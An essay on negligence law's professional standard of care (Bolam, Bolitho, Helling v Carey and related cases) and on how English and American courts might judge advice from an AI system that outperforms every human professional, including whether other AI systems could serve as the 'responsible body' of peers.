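# Standards of care based on professional practice, and advisers that no human professional can judge

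## What a standard of care is, and what professional peers contribute to it

A standard of care is the level of conduct that the law requires of a person who owes a duty to another. Drivers owe such a duty to other road users, manufacturers to the people who use their goods, and doctors, solicitors and financial advisers to the people who rely on their advice. A judge can use common experience to decide whether a reasonable driver would have braked sooner, but not to decide how a doctor should have read a scan or how an adviser should have invested a trust fund. Courts therefore usually judge professionals by what competent members of the same profession would have done, which they learn from expert witnesses from that profession.

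A standard of care based on professional practice requires peers, meaning practitioners skilled enough in the same work to judge whether someone did it competently. An AI system that outperformed every human professional at a task (a "superhuman adviser") might have no such peers. A court would then need another way to decide whether anyone had been careless over its advice.

### The elements of negligence

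Negligence is the part of civil law that deals with careless harm. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant's conduct fell below the standard of care (the breach), that the breach caused harm, and that the harm is a loss that the law compensates. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, splits causation into two questions. The first is whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and the second is whether harm of that sort was a reasonably foreseeable consequence of it.

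Suppose a doctor tells a patient that a lump needs no investigation, and the lump turns out to be cancer. The doctor plainly owed the patient a duty of care, and whether the doctor breached it depends on what a competent doctor would have concluded about the lump that day. Even if the doctor was careless, the patient's claim may fail on causation, because the cancer may already have been beyond treatment.

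A bad result does not prove breach. Berz (2026) writes in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that liability attaches to an unreasonable choice, and a reasonable choice can be wrong. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), one of the cases she cites, two patients were left paralysed after spinal anaesthetics in 1947 because disinfectant had seeped into the glass ampoules through cracks too fine to see. The Court of Appeal found no negligence because nobody in the profession knew of the danger at the time. A careless adviser whose client escapes harm has still breached the standard, but the client has no loss to sue for.

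Outside the professions, courts mostly set the standard by weighing several factors. Berz lists the likelihood of the harm, its seriousness, the burden of a precaution and the usefulness of the defendant's activity to society. The American judge Learned Hand expressed the core of this as an inequality in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. A £100 check is worth making against a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing £200,000, because the expected loss is £200. English judges use the same factors to guide their judgment but seldom do the calculation.

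### Custom as evidence and custom as the test

Professional custom is what members of a profession ordinarily do in a given situation. In most of negligence law, custom is only evidence. If every firm in a trade takes a precaution, a defendant who skipped it needs to explain why, and if no firm takes it, the precaution may cost too much or achieve too little. A court can still find the whole trade's practice inadequate. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost coal barges in a gale off the American east coast. Neither tug had a working radio to receive weather forecasts, and few tug owners then supplied one. Judge Learned Hand, writing for the appeal court, still held the owners liable, reasoning that an entire trade can be slow to adopt a cheap and useful device.

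English law treated doctors differently and made custom itself the test. Under the Bolam rule of 1957, a doctor is not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. This body is a group of competent practitioners and need not be a majority. The House of Lords added in *Bolitho* that the opinion must have a logical basis.

According to Berz, courts defer to a profession's customs, though not to those of tug owners, because judges use professional custom as a proxy for their own assessment. A judge cannot weigh the risks and benefits of a medical procedure, but doctors have presumably done so in settling on a practice, so the court relies on their conclusion. Custom is also easier to establish than reasonableness, protects defendants from a judge's own biases and makes judgments more predictable. However, a doctor who tries a new method that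 is better on average risks liability when it fails, while a colleague who keeps to the old method can defeat every claim.

American law has recently loosened the link between professional custom and the standard of care. According to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers whose Restatements set out American common law, finalised a Restatement on medical malpractice in 2024. It adopts a "reasonable physician" standard, which custom informs but does not determine.

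The difference between the two treatments matters a good deal for a superhuman adviser, because where custom is the test, a court that finds no custom has no test to apply. Where custom is only evidence, the court can still weigh risk against burden, though it will probably need an expert to supply the figures.

### Four jobs that peers do

Professional peers set the level of skill a court expects, as well as reporting what is customary. A court compares a family doctor with competent family doctors and a heart surgeon with competent heart surgeons. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos that publishes opinions on how English law applies to new technology, made the same kind of comparison in July 2026 when it considered whether professionals can be negligent for failing to use AI. According to the Legal Futures article *Lawyers “could be negligent”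 for failing to use AI*, the comparison is with a "reasonable professional of a comparable rank/specialism" and depends on professional bodies' guidance and expert evidence.

The standard of care is ordinary competence, so a superhuman adviser would nearly always meet it, even if a botched software update had made it much worse than it was the week before. English courts can require more of defendants who have relevant knowledge beyond the ordinary; Berz cites *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011) for this. But someone still has to tell the court what a person with that knowledge would have done.

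Many professional problems have several defensible answers, and peers also identify the range of acceptable ones. Written guidelines help define that range. According to Berz, a doctor who follows guidance from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence will ordinarily have strong evidence of reasonable practice, unless the guidance is demonstrably flawed. But a superhuman adviser's best advice may lie outside the range because no human has thought of it. The Law Commission describes a match played by AlphaGo, the first AI system to defeat a professional at the board game Go. Expert observers thought one of its moves was unwise, and only the later course of the game showed that it was prudent. If a court had needed expert evidence when the move was played, the experts would have condemned the move.

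An expert witness also explains the considerations for and against a decision, so that the court can see whether the defendant's choice is coherent. A clinician who departs from established protocols without saying why invites an inference of negligence. The Law Commission notes that even the developers of a machine learning system find it hard to know why it produced a given output. A human expert can construct reasons why the system's advice might be sound, but these may not be the reasons that produced it.

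Finally, peers help establish whether consent was valid. Patients and clients decide for themselves, and their consent counts only if it is informed and free. In medicine, the adviser must explain what a proposed intervention involves, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives. Other professionals know the risks of a course of action and the alternatives a competent adviser would have mentioned, so they can tell a court what the client should have heard. An independent professional can also speak to the client before they agree, to find out whether anyone is pressuring them. Noticing pressure takes a different skill from judging the advice, so peers may well still be able to do it when they can no longer do the rest of their work.

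### What "outperforms every human professional" can mean

How much of this work peers could still do depends on what we mean by calling the adviser superior. Suppose a thousand patients have a disease, and the best specialists detect it in 900 of them while a machine detects it in 950. The machine is better on average, but it may still miss patients whom the specialists would have found. If 20 patients are missed by both, the machine finds 80 whom the specialists would have missed and misses 30 whom they would have found. Anyone who sues over the machine's failure to diagnose them is one of the 50 patients it missed, and 30 of those 50 can truthfully say that a human would have caught the disease.

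Humans and AI systems seem to err on different cases. Berz describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses on about 2,100 realistic written cases, in which mixed groups of humans and AI systems were more accurate than either alone because their errors differed. Courts have their own reasons to be careful with averages. In litigation over oral contraceptives and asbestos, English judges were reluctant to treat population statistics as proof of what caused one person's illness. An average is even less informative about a patient from a group that the training data covered badly.

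In the same study, groups of AI systems were more accurate than 85 per cent of the doctors. The other 15 per cent did at least as well and could act as peers. An adviser has no human equal only if it is better than the best practitioner. Even then, somebody may be able to check its work, since checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Mathematicians can verify a proof that none of them could have written, and a junior solicitor can establish whether a precedent cited by a machine exists. The legal concern is an adviser whose answers people can neither find for themselves nor check.

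Some advice can be checked against a confirmed outcome, a later fact that shows whether the advice was right without relying on a peer's opinion, such as a biopsy result for a suspected tumour. Biopsies provide this check unevenly, because doctors take them mainly from patients whose scans look suspicious, and a wrongly reassuring answer may stay hidden for years. Other advice can never be checked this way. A client who settles a lawsuit does not learn what the trial would have brought, and a patient who declines an operation does not learn how it would have gone. Over thousands of confirmed cases, a court could learn how often an adviser is right without asking any expert to judge the answers. It has no such record for advice without confirmed outcomes, so the loss of peers matters most there.

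### Who the defendant is

An AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can sue it. A claimant has to sue a person or company behind the advice, such as the developer, the firm that deployed the system, or the professional who supervised its use. There may be many possible defendants. The Law Commission describes a hospital diagnostic tool for which one company supplies the underlying model, another adapts it, a specialist prepares the data and a software company builds the rest. The healthcare provider probably owes its patients a duty of care. But if it used the tool as intended and acted reasonably, the patient may be unable to show a breach, and it is unclear which of the companies that helped make the tool also owe the patient a duty.

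The most direct official answer so far is the Taskforce's legal statement of July 2026, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. It covers only unintended harm and concludes that existing law can deal with most disputes. The statement is not binding, as Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) points out, and Law Gazette reports its caveat that gaps may open where a claimant has to prove what caused an autonomous system's decision.

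When it considers the supervising professional, the statement treats AI as a tool. Legal Futures lists the professional's likely failings, including using a system without due diligence and failing to oversee its outputs. This approach is sensible for tools whose work the professional can follow, but it is less clear what oversight would involve when the AI has better judgment than the professional.

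A firm that deploys a chatbot may be held responsible for what the chatbot tells people. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements (cited in Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). The tribunal needed no expert because it could compare the chatbot's answer with the airline's published policy. English courts have not yet decided whether an AI can make a statement on a company's behalf.

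Developers are harder to hold liable in England. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* (2026) summarises the Taskforce's view that makers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm. Their risk of liability grows with the system's autonomy, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. A claimant might prefer strict product liability, which requires proof of a defect but not of carelessness, but Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* explains that the British statute probably does not cover pure software. Vos (2026) noted in his *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* that the European Union's new Product Liability Directive does extend to software and AI systems, while the European Commission has withdrawn its proposal for a separate AI liability directive.

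The choice of defendant and claim also determines what the court compares. In a claim against a supervising solicitor, the court compares that solicitor with other solicitors who use such tools. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) discuss, a mother blamed a chatbot's design for her son's death. The American court treated the app as a product because she alleged design defects, and that claim does not involve a comparison with any profession's practice. A pending American suit, *Nippon Life*, is closer to a claim about the advice itself. As Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* describes it, the claimant accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence through ChatGPT, and so treats the developer as a provider of professional services. If a court accepted that framing in a negligence claim, it would have to decide which professionals to compare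 the system with.

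## Bolam and Bolitho: conduct tested against a responsible body of doctors

English courts compare professionals with their peers using a method from a 1957 jury trial. Competent doctors disagreed about the psychiatric treatment at issue, and the jury did not have to decide which of them were right.

### Electroconvulsive therapy at Friern Hospital

John Bolam, a salesman with depression, returned to Friern Hospital as a patient in August 1954. A consultant recommended electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors pass a current through the brain to set off a convulsion. On 23 August a senior registrar, Dr Allfrey, gave him his second treatment, without a muscle relaxant. Nurses supported Bolam's chin and shoulders and stood ready to catch him if he fell, but they did not restrain his limbs. The convulsion drove the heads of both thigh bones through their sockets, dislocating his hips and fracturing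 his pelvis on each side.

Bolam sued the hospital in *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), arguing that the doctors should have warned him of the risk of fracture, used a relaxant, and, without one, at least held him down. The judge, Mr Justice McNair, told the jury to apply a single test to all three complaints. English law now has a separate rule for warnings, from *Montgomery*.

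Everyone at the trial accepted that relaxants practically eliminated fractures. But relaxants required an anaesthetic, and the defence doctors believed using them carried a risk of death. One witness had seen only one hip-socket fracture in 50,000 patients. Friern's consultant could account for eight deaths after the therapy, at least five of them with relaxants and one without. These figures could not show which form of treatment carried the greater risk of death, because nobody told the jury how many patients had received each. Friern also reserved relaxants for patients with conditions such as arthritis or a recent fracture, who may have been frailer to begin with.

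Doctors also disagreed about whether holding a patient down prevented fractures or caused them. Allfrey's teachers had told him that a stick held firmly at both ends breaks more easily than one with a free end.

Bolam's own expert, Dr Randall, had used relaxants for every patient since 1953. When McNair asked him whether a doctor who did not use them in August 1954 fell below the standard of a competent practitioner, Randall replied that "one could not say that". He did describe a doctor who used neither drugs nor restraint as foolhardy. But he accepted that a competent body of doctors believed restraint made fractures more likely. Doctors from two other hospitals testified that they followed the same practice as Friern.

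McNair told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he does what "a responsible body of medical men skilled in that particular art" accepts as proper. This holds even if another body of doctors disagrees, and the jury need not decide which practice is better. But a doctor cannot rely on a mere personal belief in a technique, or persist with a method that nearly all informed medical opinion has rejected. McNair's example was a surgeon who still refused to believe in anaesthetics or antiseptics. He also warned the jurors not to judge what happened in 1954 by what doctors knew in 1957. The jury found for the hospital.

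The jury therefore never had to establish whether routine relaxants would have killed more patients than they saved from injury. That was fortunate, because the evidence to answer the question did not exist. Even if someone had collected national figures showing that relaxants were much safer, Friern would still have had a defence under the same rule until the profession changed its mind.

In *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority* (1984), the House of Lords, then the highest court, confirmed that judges may not find a doctor negligent merely because they prefer one responsible body of medical opinion to another. Two consultants thought their patient probably had tuberculosis but feared Hodgkin's disease, so they carried out an exploratory operation without waiting for the result of a tuberculosis test. The operation damaged a nerve serving her vocal cords. The trial judge preferred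 the evidence of her expert, who would have waited. Lord Scarman accepted that a court might have such a preference, but said "that is no basis for a conclusion of negligence" (quoted in Mulheron, 2010, *Trumping Bolam*). Otherwise, whether a doctor who followed a respectable practice was negligent would depend on which expert the judge found more impressive.

A responsible body can be very small. Mulheron cites *De Freitas v O'Brien* (1995), in which eleven specialist spinal surgeons were enough. The test now applies to any profession that requires special skill, but lawyers generally confine it to decisions that call for professional judgment. It does not protect a surgeon who operates on the wrong knee, even if other surgeons have done the same.

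By the 1990s some academic lawyers thought that judges had given up too much control over what the law requires of doctors. Keown (1995), in *The Rise and Rise of "the Bolam Test"*, urged the courts to take it back. The House of Lords had an opportunity to do so in 1997.

### The doctor who did not attend

Patrick Bolitho was two years old when he went into St Bartholomew's Hospital with croup in January 1984. At 12.40 one afternoon he turned white and struggled to breathe. The ward sister telephoned Dr Horn, the senior paediatric registrar, who said she would come but did not. Patrick had a second episode at two o'clock. Horn was in a clinic and said she had asked a junior colleague to go, but the colleague apparently never received the message. Patrick seemed to recover quickly both times. At about half past two his airway blocked completely and his heart stopped. He suffered severe brain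 damage and later died.

The health authority admitted that Horn had breached her duty by neither attending nor sending a deputy, but the parties disputed causation. Fordham recounts in *The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998) that intubating Patrick (putting a tube into his windpipe to keep it open) before the last episode would have prevented the cardiac arrest. The court therefore had to decide whether Horn would have intubated him if she had come.

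Horn said that she would not have intubated even if she had attended, and the judge believed her. If that had decided the case, a doctor could escape liability for one careless act by testifying that she would have committed another. So the court also had to decide whether it would have been negligent to attend and not intubate. Spencer (1998), in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, calls this "secondary negligence". The court therefore applied the Bolam test, which is normally used to decide breach, to causation as well.

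Five experts testified for Patrick that any competent doctor would have intubated him, certainly after the second episode. Three defence experts, led by Dr Dinwiddie of Great Ormond Street, said that intubation would have been inappropriate because Patrick's symptoms were not those of a child progressively running short of oxygen. The trial judge saw the strength of the argument that intubation was the safe option, but he thought that acting on it would mean substituting his own views for those of medical experts. He therefore found for the defence.

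The case reached the House of Lords in 1997. Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that expert approval of what a doctor did protects him from liability only if the experts' opinion has a logical basis. Where a practice involves risks and benefits, the judge must be satisfied that the experts have "directed their minds to the question of comparative risks and benefits" and reached a defensible conclusion. The High Court quoted this passage in *Luc Jones v Taunton and Somerset NHS Foundation Trust*. If an opinion cannot withstand logical analysis, the judge may hold that the doctors who share it are not a responsible body. Lord Browne-Wilkinson expected this to happen very seldom.

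The defence still won because intubation also had drawbacks. Doctors would have had to anaesthetise and ventilate a small child who had apparently recovered twice. An expert who thought a complete blockage was unlikely could rationally decide against intubating. The Lords only had to find that Dinwiddie had weighed the considerations and reached a conclusion that a sensible person could hold, not that he was right.

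Fordham objects that choosing between conflicting witnesses is one of a trial judge's main tasks. Five specialists had given the judge a medical basis for finding against Horn, so he would not have been relying on a layman's hunch. As the law stood, he could find against Horn only by declaring the views of distinguished witnesses insupportable, and she doubts that many judges would.

Another critic, the anaesthetist and barrister R. D. Jones, argues in *Case analysis* (2002) that the decision was medically illogical and that the court should have considered whether the hospital had a safe system of care for a child whose airway might close. This was probably a better issue for a court to try, because a judge needs far less expert help to understand why nobody answered two urgent calls than to decide whether a child needed a tube in his throat.

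### How judges look for a logical basis

Lord Browne-Wilkinson cited two earlier cases in which courts had rejected professional opinion. In *Hucks v Cole* (1968), a doctor knew that his patient's infected skin contained organisms that could cause septicaemia, but did not give her penicillin. Several distinguished doctors said they would have done the same. The Court of Appeal upheld a finding of negligence because the danger was grave, the precaution was cheap and easy, and the reasons for omitting it did not stand up to analysis.

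The other example, *Edward Wong Finance v Johnson Stokes & Master* (1984), concerned lawyers. Solicitors in Hong Kong followed a local custom of paying over their client's money in exchange for the other side's promise to deliver the documents, and the other solicitor disappeared with the money. The Privy Council, which heard appeals from Hong Kong, held that the custom was negligent. Fordham points out that judges are lawyers themselves and so were much better placed to condemn it. Courts may therefore examine a profession's reasoning more closely when judges can follow more of it.

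*Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999) was the first prominent sign that a doctor could lose under *Bolitho*. A general practitioner visited a man who was still unwell days after a head injury and did not send him back to hospital. An expert supported the decision, but the Court of Appeal upheld the finding of negligence. In Berz's reading, the small likelihood of serious harm made the failure to refer him logically indefensible. The judge did not need an exact probability, because even a small risk that a man will lose his life or his faculties justifies a trip to hospital.

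The decision left *Maynard* intact. Mulheron quotes the appeal court approving the trial judge's reminder to herself that she could not simply prefer one competent body of opinion to another. The judge was entitled to reject the defence opinion only because its weighing of risk was flawed. In *Mellor v Sheffield Teaching Hospitals* (2004), which Mulheron also collects, doctors discharged a patient with chest pain and several risk factors for heart disease without doing a heart scan, and the judge thought the balance of risk and benefit pointed "overwhelmingly" towards the scan. Fordham was therefore too pessimistic, though judges still describe such findings as rare.

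*C v North Cumbria University Hospitals NHS Trust* (2014) concerned a midwife who gave a second dose of a drug to induce labour. Mr Justice Green set out how a judge should assess expert evidence, and considered separately what "responsible", "reasonable" and "logical" mean. Another High Court judge later adopted his analysis and explained why the words need separating. A highly eminent expert will usually hold logical opinions, but a court should not accept them without proper analysis. An expert whose opinion fails that analysis may still be respectable and responsible in general. A judge can therefore reject an opinion without disparaging the witness, which makes rejection easier than Fordham feared.

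But although *Bolitho* lets the judge make the final decision, medical experts must first explain what there was to weigh. In *Burne v A* (2006), also in Mulheron's collection, a general practitioner was consulted about a child with a shunt, a tube that drained fluid from his brain. The doctor asked open questions instead of specific ones about vomiting or headaches, and diagnosed a respiratory infection. The shunt was actually blocked, and the child suffered brain damage. The Court of Appeal ordered a retrial because nobody had asked the medical experts whether the doctor's approach was logical, and a court had to hear their answer before it could reject the practice.

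### The tests applied to a superhuman adviser

Robert Kellar KC, a barrister writing in *Counsel* magazine, considers what happens when an AI system recommends something that no responsible body of doctors would support. One of his examples is a combination of cancer drugs that leading oncologists find counterintuitive. Suppose the usual treatment saves 60 of every 100 patients and the system's combination would save 70, but no oncologist would have thought of it or can see why it works.

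If a doctor prescribes the combination and her patient dies of a side effect, she cannot use the Bolam defence, because no body of doctors accepts the prescription as proper. McNair also quoted a Scottish judge's definition from *Hunter v Hanley* (1955), under which a doctor is negligent if no doctor of ordinary skill, taking ordinary care, would have failed in the same way. Her prescription fits that definition closely, since no ordinary doctor would have written it. A colleague who keeps to the usual treatment loses ten more patients in every hundred, but every oncologist in the country can testify that he did nothing wrong.

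Strictly, the Bolam rule defines only when a doctor is *not* negligent, so a court could still find, on some other ground, that a doctor took reasonable care in prescribing something no responsible body of doctors supports. English judges have occasionally approved an untried treatment in advance, as in *Simms v Simms*, but few patients can go to court before treatment.

The rule would give developers a bad incentive if courts applied it to the advice itself. A company could train its system to recommend only what ordinary doctors recommend, and call those doctors as witnesses to defend every answer. The system's most valuable advice would also be the riskiest for the company, which would have good reason to suppress it.

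One possible solution is to describe the doctor's practice as "following a system that has proved more accurate than oncologists" rather than "prescribing these two drugs". If a responsible body of doctors follows the system, following it is an accepted practice, whatever it recommends. Kellar suggests something similar when he compares using AI with referring a patient to a specialist. A family doctor who sends a patient to a cardiologist and acts on the reply does not have to check the cardiologist's work.

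I think this is right about the prescribing doctor, provided her reliance was sensible, but it doesn't settle how to judge the advice she relied on. When a cardiologist's advice goes wrong, the patient can sue the cardiologist, and the court will hear from other cardiologists. If the system's advice goes wrong, the court must still find a way to judge the system, because otherwise general acceptance of the system would excuse even its worst recommendations.

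*Bolitho* looks more promising because it directs attention to reasons, but a conscientious judge applying it to the drug combination might well find the better treatment illogical. An oncologist can list the known side effects and the expected benefits, but only the system has detected the main benefit. Judged on what the oncologist can state, the prescription looks like a serious risk taken for very little. The developer could offer the system's own explanation, but the court would then have to establish whether the stated reasons were the real ones. Kellar adds that the system's reasons may not be readily intelligible to humans.

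But the judge may not need to know why the combination works. Lord Browne-Wilkinson required the risks and benefits to be weighed, which doctors do even for drugs whose mechanism they do not understand. If researchers had tried the combination on 2,000 patients, a statistician could give the court the survival and side-effect rates, and the judge could compare them with those of the usual treatment. Berz observes that doctors need not know the details of a drug trial, because they can rely on its having met clear standards of safety and efficacy. She thinks the approval marks that regulators currently require for medical AI provide no comparable assurance.

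A clinical trial helps only when many patients receive the same treatment. A superhuman adviser might design a treatment for one patient, combining drugs, doses and timings in a way that nobody has used before and perhaps nobody will use again. The court could then learn that the system is right in, say, 95 per cent of cases, but not what the risks and benefits were for this patient. Relying on the overall figure would be like accepting a professor's opinion because he is a professor, which the courts that follow *C v North Cumbria* do not allow. An accuracy score gives the court a reason to consider the system's advice, but does not show that a particular piece of advice has a logical basis.

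Courts should still be able to use *Bolitho* to reject some bad advice. If a system told a man with a recent head injury to stay at home, experts could explain the danger as they did in *Marriott*, and the company would have to answer them. The company should not benefit from withholding how the system works either, since Berz argues that courts can already draw inferences against a party that fails to preserve or disclose information within its control. But such an inference concerns the company's record-keeping, so a company could be liable for excellent advice that it had documented badly.

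### Could other AI systems be the responsible body?

If no human is skilled enough to judge the adviser, a court might turn to other AI systems that are. The wording of the Bolam test gives this some support, because it requires a body "skilled in that particular art" and, by assumption, only machines would have the skill. *De Freitas* shows that the body can be small. An AI system could also avoid hindsight more easily than a human expert. McNair had to warn his jurors against hindsight, and an expert who knows that the patient died cannot easily forget it. A court could give the patient's file, as it stood on the day of the advice, to a version of the AI system that had never learned the outcome.

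Agreement among such systems may be weak evidence that they are right, because developers train them on much of the same text, including the same medical literature, and sometimes train one system on the output of another. Two systems may therefore agree because they have learned the same mistake. If five systems each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, a unanimous answer will be wrong about four times in ten million. But if all five give the wrong answer to the same 3 per cent of questions, and only their remaining errors are independent, a unanimous answer will be wrong about 3.3 per cent of the time, even though each system is still right 95 per cent of the time. A single system is wrong 5 per cent of the time, so agreement from four others reduces the chance of error by only about a third.

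Berz describes a diagnostic study in which mixed groups of humans and machines did best. The study does not show how far the machines share errors, but it suggests that a human who is less accurate than the machines could still contribute to a panel of machines.

Human experts are not fully independent either. Allfrey left patients' limbs free because his teachers did, and he found the same practice when he moved to Friern. No rule required the witnesses in *Bolam* to have reached their views separately, but they had worked in different hospitals with different patients, and their experiences had led them to different views. Dr Page of the Three Counties Hospital had become wary of relaxants after a colleague who had been given them died on the operating table. Systems trained on the same written record would have much less of this variety, unless developers gave them separate data.

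A court would also need someone to vouch for the systems. In *Bolam* it could rely mainly on the witnesses' posts for this, since a deputy superintendent of a large mental hospital has satisfied a series of examiners and employers who understood psychiatry. Human examiners cannot vouch for a superhuman system in the same way, because they understand less than it does. Other AI systems could examine it, but then somebody would have to vouch for them.

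Alternatively, a court could admit as "peers" only systems that had done well over thousands of cases with confirmed outcomes. But if such a record exists for the advice in question, the court can look at the defendant system's own record and does not need the panel's opinion. If the advice has no confirmed outcomes, the court has no record by which to choose the panel. A system's successes on checkable questions should still count for something on uncheckable ones, just as we trust a heart surgeon on a difficult judgment call because of her results in ordinary operations. How much they should count is uncertain, because machine performance can drop sharply outside familiar cases. Berz cites a 2025 study of models that predict when hospital patients are in danger, some of which missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries. Such models can have excellent overall statistics and still do badly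 with unusual patients. They are far simpler than the adviser imagined here, but a court would want evidence that the adviser did not have the same problem.

I think the most serious difficulty comes from the rule in *Maynard* against choosing between responsible bodies. The rule is tolerable among humans because expert support is hard to get. A surgeon who defends an indefensible operation risks her reputation, and she owes a duty to the court that overrides any obligation to the side paying her. But a company could put the same file, in as many wordings as it liked, to a hundred AI systems at little cost and present only the three that approved. If those three counted as a responsible body, the other ninety-seven would be irrelevant, and hardly any advice would be negligent. To prevent this, a court would have to fix in advance which systems to consult and what to ask them, and require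 the parties to disclose every answer.

Under those conditions, other systems might be more useful to claimants than to defendants. Agreement proves little when systems share their mistakes, but shared mistakes are less likely to explain disagreement. If nine comparable systems reject the tenth's advice, the tenth could have a fault of its own, such as one caused by a botched update, or it might have detected something the others missed. Under *Maynard*, a court could not find negligence on the disagreement alone, but the disagreement would give the claimant good reason to demand the tenth system's test results and update history.

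## Helling v Carey and Simms v Simms: courts deciding against or without professional practice

In Helling v Carey (1974), an American court held two ophthalmologists negligent for omitting a test that their profession did not routinely give to patients of the plaintiff's age. In Simms v Simms (2002), an English judge approved infusing a drug into the brains of two dying teenagers, although no doctor had ever tried it on a patient with their disease. Both courts had to decide on some basis other than professional practice. The Bolam test would probably have protected the ophthalmologists, since experts on both sides described their practice as normal, and it was little help with the infusion because there was no existing practice to compare it with.

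### The T.J. Hooper and Learned Hand's formula

The court in *Helling v Carey* relied on *The T.J. Hooper*, the 1932 case about tugs that had no working radios. Learned Hand wrote in that case that "Courts must in the end say what is required", and he thought some precautions so necessary that a defendant is not excused for omitting them even if everyone else omits them too. Hand needed little help from tug owners to reach this view, because any judge can see that a captain who hears a gale forecast may stay in harbour, and that a radio costs far less than a barge full of coal.

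Hand did no arithmetic in that case. His formula, B < P × L, came fifteen years later in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), after a barge with nobody on board broke away from a pier in New York harbour. B was the burden of keeping an attendant on the barge, P the chance of a breakaway and L the likely loss. Hand had no figures for any of them, and reasoned from the crowded wartime harbour and the short January days. But if somebody can supply the figures, a court can apply the formula without hearing what other barge owners do.

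### A glaucoma test for patients under 40

Barbara Helling first saw Dr Thomas Carey and Dr Robert Laughlin in 1959 about short-sightedness, and they fitted her with contact lenses. From 1963 she came back repeatedly with irritated eyes, which they blamed on the lenses. In October 1968 Carey measured the pressure in her eyes for the first time and found that she had glaucoma. In her form of the disease, fluid drains too slowly from the eye, and the rising pressure gradually destroys the optic nerve. Helling was 32 and had lost almost all her peripheral vision. Carey thought she had probably had the disease for at least ten years.

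The case reached the Supreme Court of Washington as *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Experts on both sides had testified that ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma unless their symptoms suggested it. Carey explained that this was because 2 or 3 per cent of people over 40 had the disease, compared with about "one in 25,000 people or less" under 40. The jury had found for the doctors.

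The Supreme Court reversed the verdict, held the doctors negligent as a matter of law, and sent the case back for a trial on damages alone. The judges described the pressure test as simple, harmless, relatively inexpensive and certain to detect the disease. They thought the one patient in 25,000 was entitled to the same protection as patients over 40.

The judges quoted *The T.J. Hooper* but did not use Hand's formula or give a price for the test. For *Physicians and Surgeons—Malpractice—Court Disregard for the Standard of the Profession*, Peizer (1975) asked optometrists around Seattle what they charged, and the answers ranged from $5 to $10. With a risk of 1 in 25,000, finding each case would cost $125,000 at $5 a test (more than $700,000 at today's prices) or $250,000 at $10 a test. For patients over 40, whose risk is 2 per cent, finding each case would cost only $250 at $5 a test.

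On these figures, the formula favours testing younger patients if the loss of their sight counts for more than $125,000. A jury might well value a young woman's sight at more than that. But a single test would not be enough, because a patient with healthy eyes at 20 can develop glaucoma at 30. Justice Utter, one of the judges, noted that pressure is usually high for five to ten years before it does permanent damage, so doctors would have to test about every five years. If 1 person in 25,000 develops glaucoma before 40, and doctors test everyone at 20, 25, 30 and 35, they spend $500,000 per case. Whether the doctors were careless could therefore depend on details that nobody had examined at the trial.

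It is also unclear whether 1 in 25,000 was the right probability for Helling. Carey's figure covered everyone under 40, most of whom never see an ophthalmologist. Helling had seen hers about ten times with eye complaints. If the risk among such patients was even 1 in 2,500, a $5 test would cost $12,500 per case found, and the doctors would have little excuse for not testing her.

I don't think the court's reasoning can replace this calculation. The judges argued from the one person who turned out to have the disease, and for her the test would have been worth $5. But her doctors could not have known in 1963 that she had it. If everyone is entitled to any harmless test that would have saved them, the probability of the disease no longer matters, and doctors must look for every rare condition in every patient.

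### The criticism and the legislature's response

Peizer supports this objection with prices. Many other diagnostic procedures were also simple, cheap and safe, including blood counts, urine tests and electrocardiograms, and general practitioners in Seattle charged between $150 and $300 for the whole set. A patient who received all of them at every visit would pay a lot for very little benefit. Peizer feared that the decision would encourage such "defensive medicine", in which doctors order tests to protect themselves from lawsuits. In a 1974 survey, 80 per cent of the doctors who replied said that they already practised defensively, but only 35 per cent of the sample replied, and doctors who worried about lawsuits may have been more likely to do so.

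He also compares the 0.004 per cent risk in *Helling* with the risks in earlier cases. A Wisconsin court had excused a doctor who prescribed a drug with a 1 per cent chance of an adverse reaction, and a Washington court had treated a 0.75 per cent chance of perforating a patient's gullet as too remote to require a warning. But even a small risk can justify a precaution that is cheap enough, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than the $300 bill.

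Peizer's most damaging criticism is that the judges got some of the medicine wrong. A Seattle ophthalmologist told him that patients can have high pressure without glaucoma and glaucoma without high pressure. The instrument could also scratch the cornea. If the test misses a third of cases, the cost of finding one rises from $125,000 to $187,500. Patients with healthy eyes but high pressure will also need further tests. No expert at the trial had criticised the profession's practice, so the judges relied on their own understanding of how well the test worked.

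Justice Utter agreed with the result but was uneasy about calling the doctors careless. They had taken every precaution their profession prescribed, and he found it illogical for judges without medical training to say that the doctors had fallen short. He preferred to call the decision close to strict liability, or liability without fault. He thought Helling should not have to bear the loss, because she was innocent and the doctors could have prevented her blindness with a harmless test. A court that reasons this way does not need to know what a competent doctor would have done. But Peizer doubts that this approach would work across medicine, because courts would have to decide which bad results deserve compensation when a doctor has taken a sensible risk to prevent something worse.

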